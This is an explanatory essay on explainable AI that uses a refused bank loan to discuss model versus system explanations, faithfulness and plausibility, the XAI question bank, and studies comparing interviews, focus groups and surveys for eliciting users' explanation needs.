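# Choosing What an AI System Should Explain to Its Users: Users' Needs and the Limits of Interpretability

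## What can be explained about an AI system, and to whom

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to explain, in terms people can understand, why an AI system produced a particular output. This was easier when programmers wrote a system's rules by hand. MYCIN, a 1970s research program that diagnosed blood infections, could list the rules behind a diagnosis. Engineers train today's dominant AI systems on examples, which produces a very large collection of numbers instead of a list of rules. Anyone who deploys such a system still has to decide what to tell the people who use it or are affected by its decisions.

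### Why the numbers do not explain the output

A deep neural network is a large mathematical function. It takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or the facts on a loan form, passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic, and outputs other numbers. Each layer consists of units that multiply every number they receive by a weight, add up the products, apply a fixed operation such as turning negative totals into zero, and pass the result on. The weights and the other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. A training program sets them by comparing the network's outputs with the right answers on many examples and repeatedly adjusting all the parameters to reduce the errors. *Language Models* (2023), a guide for lay readers, put the parameter count of current networks in the trillions. Engineers design the training procedure but don't specify the resulting behaviour,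 which is why OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the resulting network as a dense web that people cannot easily decipher.

The owners of such a network can read every parameter and every intermediate result, so the common term "black box" is slightly misleading. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that its makers then have a complete description of it but still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights.

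A network that takes in 20 facts about a person, with two layers of 100 units each and a single number as output, has 12,301 parameters, which is tiny by present standards. Someone with a pocket calculator, taking ten seconds for each multiplication, could work through one case in about 34 hours. They would then have seen every step that produced the output, but could report only the values of individual units, such as 0.83 for unit 57 and zero for unit 58.

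In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can step through all its calculations in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. For example, a branch of a decision tree might carry the label "diastolic blood pressure over 150". The person who works through the network's calculations in 34 hours comes close to simulating it, though people may disagree about whether that is a reasonable time. The network is not decomposable, because nothing in ordinary training makes a unit stand for anything that has a name. Lipton does not conclude that neural networks are always more opaque than other models. A compact network may be easier to follow than a rule list of ten thousand lines, which nobody could understand as a whole.

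*Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022) draws a comparison from physics. Newton's equations completely describe how three bodies attract one another, but they yield no general formula for where the bodies will be next year. Full knowledge of the parts can leave the behaviour of the whole unexplained. An explanation of a network therefore has to summarise, leaving out most of the arithmetic. How much it can leave out depends on who is asking.

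### A refused loan

Suppose a bank screens applications for personal loans with a network like the one above. The 20 facts include income, existing debts, missed payments, length of credit history and postcode. The output is the estimated probability that the applicant will fail to repay, and the bank refuses anyone whose estimate is above 20 per cent. One applicant has an estimate of 31 per cent and is refused.

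The applicant wants to know the main reasons for the refusal and what to change before applying again. The bank clerk, who is responsible for the refusal and may have to defend it to the applicant in person, wants to know whether the recommendation is sound in this case. The bank's engineer has little interest in this applicant and wants to know where the network makes mistakes across thousands of applications.

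Many papers use a similar set of people. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) presents a software toolkit from IBM Research and matches a loan officer, a refused applicant and a bank executive each to a different method. The officer sees earlier applicants who resemble the present one. The applicant learns of a few factors that could reverse the decision. The executive gets a simpler model that imitates the complicated one. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), which describes the toolkit's later use, replaces the executive with a data scientist. It is easy to give someone an explanation that doesn't suit them. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) gives the example of telling an applicant that their credit score was similar to someone else's, which might help an AI engineer but is almost no use to the applicant.

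The view that applicants want this comes largely from reasoning about their needs. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021) describes a credit approval system, a neural network trained on real homeowners' loan data. The system's design rests on the stated assumption that users mainly want to know why they were rejected and how to get accepted. The assumption is sensible, but making it did not require asking any applicants. The example is also somewhat artificial, because a bank can avoid part of the difficulty by not using a deep network. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its credit models with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, and cited interpretability as a reason.

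An end user is a person who uses an AI system, or receives its output, without having built it. The clerk and the applicant are both end users, but the engineer is not. Some classifications divide this group further. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, reserve "end user" for someone in the clerk's position and call the applicant a "data subject", whose concerns they expect to be mostly ethical.

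### The model and the system around it

The network estimated 31 per cent, and the bank refused the application because it had chosen 20 as its limit. Explaining the model means explaining why the network computed 31 and not 15. An explanation of the system covers everything the bank has built around that computation, including which records it fed in and for what purpose, how often the estimates turn out wrong, who is responsible for them, and how an applicant can appeal.

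The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives a good idea of how much falls on the system's side. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* lists six types of explanation that an organisation may owe to a person affected by an AI decision:

- the rationale, meaning the reasons for the decision in plain language
- responsibility, including whom to contact for a human review
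- the data behind the decision, and how the organisation used it
- the steps taken towards fairness, and whether this person received equitable treatment
- safety and performance, which takes in accuracy and reliability
- the impact on the person and on society

Of these, the rationale depends most directly on understanding the model's computation. Much of the rest comes from records, tests and policies that a well-run bank should have anyway. (The page belongs to ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance that has been under review since new data legislation became law in June 2025, so its details may change.)

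A demonstration by Open Provenance shows that software can answer some questions about a loan decision from an audit trail, without any knowledge of a network's weights. One question is whether the decision was made solely by automated means, which matters legally because Article 22 of the GDPR, the European data protection law, restricts such decisions. The software answers that it was, and lists the loan application, a credit reference and a FICO score as the data used.

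Explanations of the system also help people object to the system itself. In *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), which deals with AI in the public sector, explanations let people judge both whether a single decision is acceptable and whether the authority should be using the system at all. An applicant might accept that 31 per cent is a fair reading of the file and still object to a bank scoring people by postcode. If enough applicants object, they can challenge the policy together.

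The model and the system cannot always be explained separately, though. The ICO expects organisations to check the trained model for hidden proxies, inputs that stand in for something like race. So answering the applicant's question "was I treated like everyone else?" can require examining the model's weights, even though the question sounds like it is about the bank's conduct. Even then, explanation methods may not settle it. Ras and colleagues concluded that such methods can help reveal a suspicious pattern, but cannot by themselves determine whether a dataset was biased or an outcome unfair.

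### Terms for judging an explanation

A local explanation accounts for one output, and a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour on all inputs. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) use a rejected loan application as their example of the local kind. "Your existing debts raised the estimate" would be a local explanation, while "the estimate rises with debt for every applicant" would be global. They suggest that people need local explanations to justify a particular decision and global ones for scientific understanding or for detecting bias. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a global explanation is often impossible for a complex deep network, but local analysis is feasible in "somewhat sound ways".

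Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. If the bank blames the applicant's debts when the postcode pushed the estimate up, the explanation is unfaithful.

Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation seems convincing to a person, faithful or not. "Your debts are too high" will convince most applicants in either case. (Usage varies. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) ties plausibility to the user's understanding of the model's workings, while *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) has the sense given here.)

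In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) explain why it is dangerous to mistake a persuasive explanation for a faithful one. They imagine a judge who is given a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false explanation, and who believes the explanation describes the model's real reasoning. Asking people whether an explanation looks faithful doesn't prevent this mistake, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

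An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon make better decisions because they learn to distrust the model when punctuation is highlighted, yet every explanation misrepresents what the model relied on. Usefulness is therefore a separate property, which Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls utility and treats as complementary to faithfulness and plausibility.

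Completeness is the degree to which an explanation covers everything that mattered to the output or behaviour. The explanation "Your debts raised the estimate" may be faithful but still leave out a short credit history that counted just as much.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, since an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information by definition. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use. The bank could give a complete and faithful explanation by sending the applicant all 12,301 parameters and the arithmetic, but this would not help the applicant understand the decision.

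### The main kinds of explanation

Most explanations a designer can offer of a model's output fall into six kinds. The figures below are invented for the loan case.

- Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output: debts, plus nine percentage points; income, minus four.
- A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have to differ for the output to differ: with £3,000 less debt, the estimate would have been below 20 per cent.
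- Similar examples are earlier cases that resemble this one, shown with their outcomes.
- A simplified stand-in model, or surrogate, is a small set of rules or a short decision tree that imitates the network's outputs.
- A circuit is a small part of the network that is claimed to carry out a given behaviour, for instance a few units that respond to a run of recent missed payments.
- A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes before its answer; the loan network writes none, but a bank that used a language model might have one to show.

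The first four appear in the classification by Arya and colleagues. *Zoom In* (2020) introduced the line of research on circuits, claiming that the connections between neurons contain meaningful algorithms. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) treats such work as extending both local and global explanation. Most of these methods began as tools for specialists. In 2018, Ras and colleagues knew of none that suited lay users, though IBM's demonstration soon included a page for the bank customer.

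### Two places to start

Arya and colleagues choose among explanation methods with a decision tree that starts from a person and a question and leads to a method, if their toolkit has a suitable one. The tree sorts methods by the questions they address, and the toolkit has separate measures for how truthful the answers are. A bank that chose a method this way could learn what its applicants want to hear and tell them that, whether or not it is true. Lipton saw the same risk in the European proposals for a right to explanation, because it was unclear how anyone would prove that an explanation was correct and not "merely appeasing".

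The bank could also first establish what its engineers can truthfully say about the network, and tell applicants only that. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) argues that people who look for explainability will always be disappointed, because developers asked for the most statistically efficient way to reach an answer and never for one that people could understand. If so, the applicant may receive a few true statements that don't help with the next application.

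Should the choice of explanation start from what users need, or from what the people who run the system can truthfully tell them?

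## What counts as a need for explanation

A bank that wants to base its explanations on applicants' needs has to decide what counts as a need. People ask for explanations when they are stuck, but also when they are annoyed or mildly interested, and sometimes only because they see the option on a screen.

A person has an explanation need when a gap in their understanding of a system hinders what they are trying to do and information could close that gap. The refused applicant has such a need, because not knowing what raised the estimate makes it hard to prepare a new application.

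*Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (Unterbusch, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2023) defines the need more narrowly, as a knowledge gap that a user intends to close, and counts a gap only if the user asks about it. This is sensible for sorting written reviews, because researchers can't see a gap that nobody mentions. But under this definition, a user who doesn't notice a gap has no need for explanation, which is a problem in some of the cases below.

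### What the definition leaves out

Someone can want an explanation without needing one. A rejected applicant might prefer a letter with reasons because it feels more respectful than a bare refusal. That may be reason enough to send it, even if nothing in the letter affects what they do next. A person can also be curious about something they don't know when that gap in their knowledge doesn't hinder them, as when an accepted applicant wonders how neural networks work. If the same person were studying for an exam on neural networks, the gap would hinder them, and they would need an explanation.

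Missing features are harder to separate out because people phrase complaints about them as questions. One reviewer asked why an app had a database "where you can only add and not edit or delete". The developers could give a reason, but the reviewer still couldn't edit anything. Unterbusch and colleagues call the need for explanation a secondary concern in such cases. Of the 285 explanation needs they found in 5,564 app reviews, 136 were secondary to an error or something else the reviewer disliked about the app. Deciding which reviews contain a need is difficult in practice. One coder marked 130 of the first 1,730 reviews, but only 77 remained after two colleagues checked them.

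Then there is help with the interface. Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, asked 84 people what had confused or frustrated them about the three programs they had used most recently. Of the 315 needs they identified, 50.5 per cent were about operating the software or finding one's way around it, for example how to sort e-mails into folders automatically. Only 4.8 per cent were about an algorithm or its output. (People mostly named messengers, office programs and websites, so the second figure is a poor guide to what loan applicants want.)

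Droste and colleagues count all of these as needs for explanation, and someone who can't find the filter menu fits the wording of the definition above. But the menu question should be kept separate, because the people who wrote the software can answer it completely without understanding any neural network. Questions about how to use a system can't be separated this way when the answer depends on how its model works, as when someone wants to know how to phrase a request to a chatbot.

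A legal right to an explanation is also different from a need for one, because the law can grant an explanation to an applicant who has no use for it and deny one to someone who can't proceed without it.

### Two hard cases

Suppose the bank's letter gives the applicant's debts as the reason for the refusal, when the actual reason was the postcode. The applicant believes it, spends a year paying off debts, applies again and is refused again. During that year they would have said they needed no further explanation, and they would have been right under Unterbusch and colleagues' definition, since they had no question left to ask. Under the broader definition they needed one throughout, because they misunderstood the decision and spent a year working on the wrong problem as a result.

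People can have a need for explanation that they deny, but only if the need relates to their own aims. Without this limit, a designer could invent any number of needs, and telling people they have needs they deny may seem presumptuous. If the applicant never meant to borrow again, the false letter doesn't hinder any aim of theirs, so they have no need for an explanation, although the bank has still misled them.

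Explanations can satisfy users without much improving their understanding. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a language model would answer follow-up questions, first without and then with the model's explanations of its own answers. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. This could have happened even if the explanations were true. A designer who relied on those people's confidence would have concluded that the explanations had worked.

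The other hard case is the person who doesn't know that anything needs explaining. An applicant whose file contains somebody else's missed payments may think that 31 per cent is fair and never ask. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) reports a similar problem among people testing AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, in this case in a web browser. Many participants missed quick actions, such as adding an item to a shopping cart, and so could not accurately recall what the agent had done. One mistook a technical description of the web page for the agent's reasoning. Users don't ask about actions they didn't notice, so a designer can find this kind of need only by comparing what users believe with what happened.

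### Writing needs down as questions

"Applicants want transparency" is too vague for an engineer to act on. "Why did I get 31 per cent?" is more useful because it is fairly clear what would answer it. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) therefore represented needs as questions a user might ask, and collected them in the XAI Question Bank.

They began by surveying the kinds of explanation that existing algorithms could produce, rather than by asking users, and worked out which questions each kind could answer. They drew on earlier research for the wording, using question types collected from users of context-aware applications, which respond to things like the user's location. They then added questions about data, output and performance, for a total of nine categories. The loan questions in this table are invented.

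| Category | A question about the loan |
|---|---|
| Data | Did the bank train the network on people with credit histories as short as mine? |
| Output | What does 31 per cent mean, and what does the bank do with it? |
| Performance | How often do people with an estimate like mine repay after all? |
| How | What does the network take into account for every applicant? |
| Why | Why did I get 31 per cent? |
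| Why not | Why didn't I get less than 20 per cent, as my sister did? |
| What if | What would the estimate be if I paid off one of my credit cards? |
| How to get another result | What is the least I could change so that the bank accepts me? |
| How to keep this result | (From an accepted applicant) How far could my income fall before the bank refused me? |

Designers use the question bank to think about users, but it started as a list of questions that researchers' methods could already address. Liao and colleagues looked for missing questions by interviewing 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM. Each participant first picked an AI product whose users they knew well and listed the questions those users asked. They then went through cards with the prepared questions, and some also ranked the cards by priority.

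The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 fell into the existing categories. Liao and colleagues set aside 22 of the rest as too specific to one product. The other 24 led to five additional questions: how the system will change over time, how to improve it, why it does or doesn't use a certain piece of data, what a technical term means, and what results other people have had with it.

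"Why" questions came up for every product and often ranked at the top, usually because a result had surprised someone. To the researchers' surprise, questions about performance repeatedly ranked last, especially for users without a background in AI. The designers were reluctant to show accuracy figures, which lay people find hard to interpret. One called a confidence of 67 per cent "a stupid and hard to use metric". Their users wanted to know whether the system was good enough for a particular job, which they couldn't judge from a percentage.

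### What the designers could not answer

The most important difference for the loan case is between asking "why" and asking "why not". People who ask why something happened are often comparing it with something else they expected. One designer working on a sales inventory tool had tried LIME, a widely used feature attribution method. It could identify a boot cut as the reason a pair of trousers would not sell, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have made a difference. Another designer found that highlighting the important words in a text didn't help users understand an error and could make it look stranger.

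Some designers had trouble because the explanation covered only the model. A supply chain manager who learns that a delivery will be late needs to know why to decide what to do next. A phone call might fix a small problem, but nothing can be done about the weather. Other designers described people who were unsure how to fit the output into the rest of their work, which they couldn't learn from an explanation of the model's computation. It was also unclear how much detail to give. Doctors might want some idea of how a system makes decisions, but one designer couldn't imagine them stopping in the middle of a busy day to read about it.

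These are designers' reports about users, all from one company and mostly about tools for analysis and decision support. The designers mentioned only three user questions of the "what if" and "how to get another result" kind, although writers on loan decisions usually have the applicant ask "what should I change?" The difference may be due to the kind of tool, since a professional who uses an estimate about somebody else has less reason to ask that question than the person whose loan depends on the estimate. Commercial products also rarely offered such explanations at the time, and people seldom ask for something they haven't seen.

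### Showing people explanations instead

A designer can get around that last problem by showing people various kinds of explanation and asking which they would use. Jin, Fan and colleagues did this in the EUCA (End-User-Centered explainable AI) study, described in *Invisible Users* (2023). They recruited 32 adults with no technical knowledge of AI, mainly through online boards and through posters in libraries and community centres. The participants imagined using AI for four tasks: estimating the price of their house, predicting their risk of diabetes, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, and preparing for a biology exam with a tool that recognises birds.

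For each task, the researchers gave participants a goal, such as deciding how far to trust the AI or checking it for bias, and asked an open question about what information they would want. In a second round, they explained a set of cards, each with one form of explanation, and asked participants to choose and rank the cards for each goal. The forms included feature attribution, similar examples, counterfactual examples, rules and decision trees, along with background information such as the model's accuracy and training data.

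Participants chose feature attribution most often, in 143 of the 248 sets of choices, but their choices depended heavily on their goal. They picked the counterfactual example 18 times out of 22 when they wanted to improve their own result, but only 7 times out of 38 when they were deciding whether to trust the AI. For writing a report, they chose rules 12 times out of 14. People who wanted a better result also ignored explanations based on things they couldn't control, as a 22-year-old applicant presumably would if told that a longer credit history would have helped.

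Accuracy figures did much better here than in the IBM interviews. They were one of the two most popular cards for deciding whether to trust the AI, with 20 choices out of 38. The two results are compatible because someone deciding whether to use a system at all can use its track record, while the IBM designers were often thinking of people who already use the system and will check its output anyway.

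However, choosing a card is weak evidence of a need. Participants said they were less interested in explanations when they agreed with the AI, and some said they wouldn't waste their time on one. Yet they picked feature attribution about as often for an expected prediction (13 times out of 21) as for an unexpected one (28 out of 46). Also, only seven people clearly understood what a "typical example" was, and seven found the decision tree hard to read. The EUCA method can reveal interest in explanations people wouldn't have thought to request, but some of the interest it records may be in explanations they wouldn't have missed.

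### Which questions researchers try to answer

In *Explaining the Road Not Taken*, Shen and Huang (2021) compared the question bank with the explanations researchers were producing. They collected 218 papers from 2015 to 2020 on explaining systems that process language, and sorted the explanations into 12 formats. If a paper used several formats, they divided its weight equally among them. Feature attribution, which for text usually means highlighting words in the input, made up 43.99 per cent. The next most common format, which lays out the model's reasoning as a graph or a set of linked facts, made up 10.15 per cent.

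By then the question bank contained 43 questions. For each one, Shen and Huang looked for formats that had answered a similar question in the literature and added up their shares. The total was 74.70 per cent for "Why is this instance given this prediction?", but only 0.93 per cent each for "Why is the instance predicted P instead of Q?" and the question of how an instance should change to get a different prediction. Only three of the 218 papers had focused on counterfactual explanations. On these figures, a lot of research addresses the question of an applicant who asks why the estimate was 31 per cent, but hardly any addresses why it wasn't under 20.

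Ten questions had no format that could address them well. Most concern limits and practical use: what biases the data have, what the system can and cannot do, and whether it performs well enough for a given purpose. Another eight, such as where the data came from or how large the sample is, need no explanation method because the developers can look up the answers in their own records.

The percentages are rough, and some are too high. Shen and Huang say feature attribution answers how high a feature could go before the prediction changed, but a list of contributions doesn't contain that information. The percentages also measure researchers' attention, not whether the answers were true. Counterfactual work on language was already growing when the survey ended, and methods for tabular data such as a loan file already existed, so the bank has more options than 0.93 per cent suggests.

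Even with a suitable method, a "why not" question can be ambiguous. An applicant who asks a bank "Why did you refuse me?" might mean "Why didn't you accept me?" or "Why did you refuse me and accept my neighbour, who earns the same?" Each question needs a different comparison, so the bank may have to ask which one the applicant means.

### People who do not want explanations

All this work starts from questions people might have. *Explainable AI for Daily Scenarios from End-Users’ Perspective*, a study from Georgia Tech, looked at everyday AI applications and found that people do not naturally accept explanations in their daily lives. It discusses how designers can support people's choice to do without explanations, and what else might help people cope with an AI system's ambiguity. The finding fits the definition well, because someone who gets a bad song recommendation skips the song and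 is not hindered by not knowing why it came up.

People who do want explanations may care most about being able to follow them. In *“Good” XAI Design*, a study by the same laboratory, 87 end users valued comprehensibility above other properties. People who want to understand AI may still not use the tools for it. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) gave people software with explanations for detecting AI cyberattacks. Afterward, they still said they wanted to understand the AI systems that affect them, but the researchers concluded that their field may overestimate how willing or able lay people are to engage with explanation tools.

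A designer should take such reluctance seriously, because it is good evidence that a person feels no need for an explanation. But someone can need one without feeling the need, like the applicant whose file wrongly lists missed payments.

### Chatbots and agents

Chatbot users seem to fit the same pattern. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) analysed risks that users had reported, and only 1.23 per cent of the reports concerned explanation. Many users needed an explanation only when the stakes were high and they had to verify an answer. Some preferred not to know how the chatbot worked because they enjoyed the mystery. In the interviews in *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), people could suggest improvements in their own words. Some asked to see the model's thought process, others wanted it to be optional, and there was a strong preference for shorter answers.

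An explanation can also create new questions. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) reports that when non-experts could discuss an AI explanation, they asked 87 questions about general concepts, including "What is a deep learning model?" and "What is an explanation method?" People who need to ask these questions cannot yet use the explanation they were given.

With agents, people often have the more basic question of what the system has done. None of the nine categories covers this, since a person who asks why they got 31 per cent has already seen the result. In the study of browser agents, seven participants lost track of whether the agent was running, had hit an error, had stopped or was waiting for them. Participants in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) were surprised when an agent made their slides by writing HTML, the code behind web pages. They found the work harder to supervise because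 the tool was unfamiliar.

Showing every step does not solve this. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) argues that ChatGPT's agent mode displays too many steps for users to review, which may make them less likely to check anything. When several agents share the work, it proposes labelling each step with the agent that did it and flagging uncertainty as it builds up, for instance when one agent relied on only a few sources.

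People still ask the familiar "why not" question when they can see an agent's steps. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), users liked having an explanation beside each step but often found it insufficient. One complained that the agent never explained why it had chosen a particular option when there were several, and three wanted to ask follow-up questions.

Whether a system can answer such questions depends partly on what its developers decided to record. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) makes this point about robots that use a language model to answer questions from their logs, and offers a collection of user questions to help developers decide what to store. If a spreadsheet agent's log contains only the option the agent chose, a language model that reads the log can describe that option but can only guess about the ones the agent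 rejected.

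## Finding out what users need: interviews, surveys and observation

Developers deciding what a system should explain, or what its logs should record, need to know which questions its users have. Requirements engineers, who work out what software must do, use the word elicitation for finding out what people need by asking them, observing them or analysing what they have written. The bank could interview a few refused applicants, send a questionnaire to all of them, or record what they do on its website. Each method would miss some needs, and people who answer questions may also name needs they don't have.

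### One session, step by step

*How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Klünder, 2025) compares interviews, focus groups (group discussions led by a moderator) and an online survey. All the participants worked for a large German IT consultancy that used a web-based program for personnel management. The three methods followed the same basic script, so an interview gives a good idea of the other two.

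The interviewer greeted the participant, explained the purpose of the session, and asked about their role, age and gender, then about how long and how often they had used the program. Next, the interviewer introduced the program and gave the participant three minutes to use it, which presumably reminded them of particular screens and problems. The interviewer then briefly introduced explainability and explained what an explanation need is, since most employees would never have had a reason to think about the term.

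The interviewer then asked what the participant needed explained, without suggesting answers. After some other questions, the interviewer showed the participant a list of categories with examples and asked for further needs. The categories came from Droste and colleagues, whose survey of everyday software produced the 315 needs described earlier. They cover operating the software, the system's behaviour, privacy and security, the user interface, and domain knowledge (unfamiliar terms and other things specific to the system's field). To take an invented example, an employee might first ask what "carry-over" means on the holiday page, then see "privacy and security" on the list and realise they don't know which managers can read their sick notes.

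The researchers showed half of the interviewees the list before asking them for needs, to test whether the order mattered. A requirements engineer then sorted all the answers into categories, adding a few such as "feature missing", and the researchers counted the distinct needs. A second engineer helped with doubtful cases, but nobody measured how often two people would sort the answers the same way.

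### Interviews, focus groups and a survey compared

The researchers held two focus groups of six people and interviewed 18 others. One focus group and nine interviewees saw the list first, while the rest saw it late. The survey always showed the list late. It attracted 895 people, of whom 277 finished and 188 gave usable answers.

| Method | List of categories | People | Distinct needs | Per person | Per person-hour |
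|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus group | not yet shown | 6 | 19 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Focus group | shown late | 6 | 27 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Focus group | shown first | 6 | 23 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Interviews | not yet shown | 9 | 96 | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Interviews | shown late | 9 | 133 | 14.8 | 11.5 |
| Interviews | shown first | 9 | 105 | 11.7 | 10.1 |
| Survey | not yet shown | 188 | 327 | 1.7 | 9.2 |
| Survey | shown late | 188 | 364 | 1.9 | 9.3 |

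The rows marked "not yet shown" and "shown late" describe the same people before and after they saw the list.

When the list was shown late, an interviewee named about three times as many distinct needs as a focus group member and more than seven times as many as a survey respondent. The survey still found the most distinct needs in total because so many people took part. Repetition explains little of the gap, although people in a larger group repeat each other more, which lowers the number of distinct needs per person. Counting repeats, interviewees named an average of 16.3 needs each and survey respondents 2.5. In a focus group, six people have to share the time, and Klünder suggests that discussion also leads them towards a shared view.

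The last column counts the time of everyone involved, including the moderator. Interviews come out best, with 10.1 to 12.7 distinct needs per person-hour, followed by the survey with about 9.3 and the focus groups with 3.6 to 5.9. (These figures are recalculated from the paper's table, which prints them in the form of hours and minutes. Its "12:42" means 12.7, but the paper's text reads it as 12.42 and credits it to the interviews that began with the list, although it belongs to the answers people gave before seeing one.)

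The hourly rates are approximate. Multiplying the survey's average time by 188 gives 44 hours, but the table lists 39. Using 44 hours would lower the survey's rate to 8.2. The paper also reports two average lengths for the interviews with the late list, about 16 minutes in the text and 38 in the table. These figures may cover different parts of the session.

This measure also treats a respondent's hour and a moderator's hour as equally expensive. That makes sense when a company questions its own employees, because it pays for both. But a bank doesn't pay its applicants to fill in a questionnaire, so a survey would cost much less than this table suggests, though the bank would still have to pay someone to read the answers.

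The researchers ran no statistical tests, and each focus group result comes from a single group of six. The members of one group knew one another well, while those of the other did not, so the difference between 3.8 and 4.5 could easily be due to who was in each group. The advantage of interviews over focus groups is large enough to take more seriously, though the focus groups met in person and the interviews took place online.

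Another weakness of the survey figures is that the researchers threw out irrelevant answers, including "I have no needs", before counting. The average of 1.9 covers only people who named at least one need. Counting all 277 people who finished the survey would have given an average of 1.3. The number of people who wanted no explanations is one of the most useful things a survey could show a designer who is deciding whether to build them at all.

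### Why the list worked better late

Nine interviewees named 96 distinct needs unprompted and had a total of 133 after seeing the list. Some increase was almost inevitable, because they kept their earlier answers and got a second turn. A more informative comparison is with the nine people who saw the list first, who named only 105 even though, according to the table, both groups had just over 20 minutes for this part of the session.

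According to Klünder, showing people the categories too early makes them think less freely, but showing them later reminds them of things they had missed. The answers about privacy and security fit this explanation. None of the 96 unprompted needs concerned privacy or security, but three of the 37 additional ones did. In the survey, the number of such needs rose from one to four.

But 13 of the 37 additional needs were about domain knowledge, which interviewees had already mentioned more than anything else, so having another chance to answer may have helped too. Interviewees may also have felt obliged to come up with something for each of the five headings. The researchers counted what people said and didn't check whether any of these gaps had hindered anyone.

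Asking open questions first is still a good idea, since it takes little effort and lets the designer separate unprompted answers from prompted ones. A question about the postcode is better evidence of a need if the applicant asks it before seeing a list than if they ask it under the heading "data".

### How little the methods overlapped

Including the late list, 336 needs came only from the survey, 105 only from interviews and 22 only from focus groups. Another 30 came from more than one method, and one need came from all three. Klünder concludes that the methods bring out different perspectives and recommends combining surveys with interviews when there is enough time and money.

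The overlap would also be small if employees had several hundred needs and each person could think of only a few, even if the methods brought out the same kinds of need. Nine interviewees named 105 needs that none of the 188 survey respondents mentioned, and another nine might have named a hundred more. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to check whether the two groups of interviewees overlapped more with each other than with the survey respondents. The result also depends on how finely the engineer divided the needs, since "What does this term mean?" can count as one need or as one for every term.

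Under either explanation, a designer can't count on interviews to produce a complete list. If a bank interviewed nine applicants and none mentioned credit histories, it couldn't conclude that everyone understood them.

### Personnel software is not a neural network

The program in this comparison manages personnel records and is not a deep neural network. Even if it were, most of the employees' questions could have been answered without looking inside it. Including the late list, 54 of the 133 needs from interviews and 102 of the 364 from the survey concerned domain knowledge, while only 27 and 77, respectively, concerned the system's behaviour. Someone in the personnel department could probably answer many of the domain questions in a sentence. Another 16 needs from interviews and 58 from the survey were classed as "feature missing", and an explanation may not help with those.

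A bank can use this study's procedure, but it shouldn't expect the same mix of needs. Weber, Hußmann and Eiband (2021), in *Quantifying the Demand for Explainability*, surveyed 212 people about various kinds of software and let them describe in their own words what needed explaining. Concerns about privacy and data protection came up 42 times for systems that use machine learning, such as navigation and online shops, but only 5 times for traditional software such as office programs. People mentioned bias from skewed data 29 times for machine learning systems and never for traditional software. The employees hardly mentioned these topics in their answers about the personnel program.

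### When people say yes, and when they have to imagine

Weber and colleagues also tried to measure how much people want explanations. They asked people to rate their agreement, from one to five, with seven statements, including "I would benefit from an explanation of how the system works". The average score was 3.6 for current systems that use machine learning and 4.3 for systems that were not yet widely available, such as self-driving cars and predictive policing.

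These results suggest considerable demand for explanations, but people who keep a record of their daily use seem much less interested. Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are explanations always important?*, asked 14 people to keep a two-week diary about intelligent systems they used. The participants wanted an explanation in only 7 per cent of their entries. The researchers separately interviewed 21 people, who tended to think the benefit of an explanation would not justify the effort of viewing it.

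The two studies are compatible. A person can sincerely agree that a navigation app should explain its routes and still want an explanation on only seven journeys out of a hundred. The diary study dealt with "low-cost" systems, where mistakes presumably matter little, so people could well want explanations more often for decisions such as a refused loan. But a designer who had only the agreement scores might build explanations into every screen, and most people would ignore them most of the time.

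*Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes two reasons why asking people about explanations can produce misleading answers. One is the why-not mentality, the tendency to accept an offered explanation because there seems to be no downside. If the bank asks applicants whether they would like to see the five most important factors in their estimate, nearly all may agree. But the bank hasn't mentioned that they would have to read about the factors, or that the extra text might make the rest of the letter harder to follow.

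A designer can avoid this by asking an open question, such as "What would you want the bank to explain if it refused you?" But the person then has to imagine being refused, which introduces hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would want in an imagined situation and what they want in a real one. Someone who has never been refused a loan may expect to want a detailed account of the network, but after an actual refusal may only want to know whether to try another bank. People may also underestimate how much explanation they will want, since they can't easily foresee what will confuse them.

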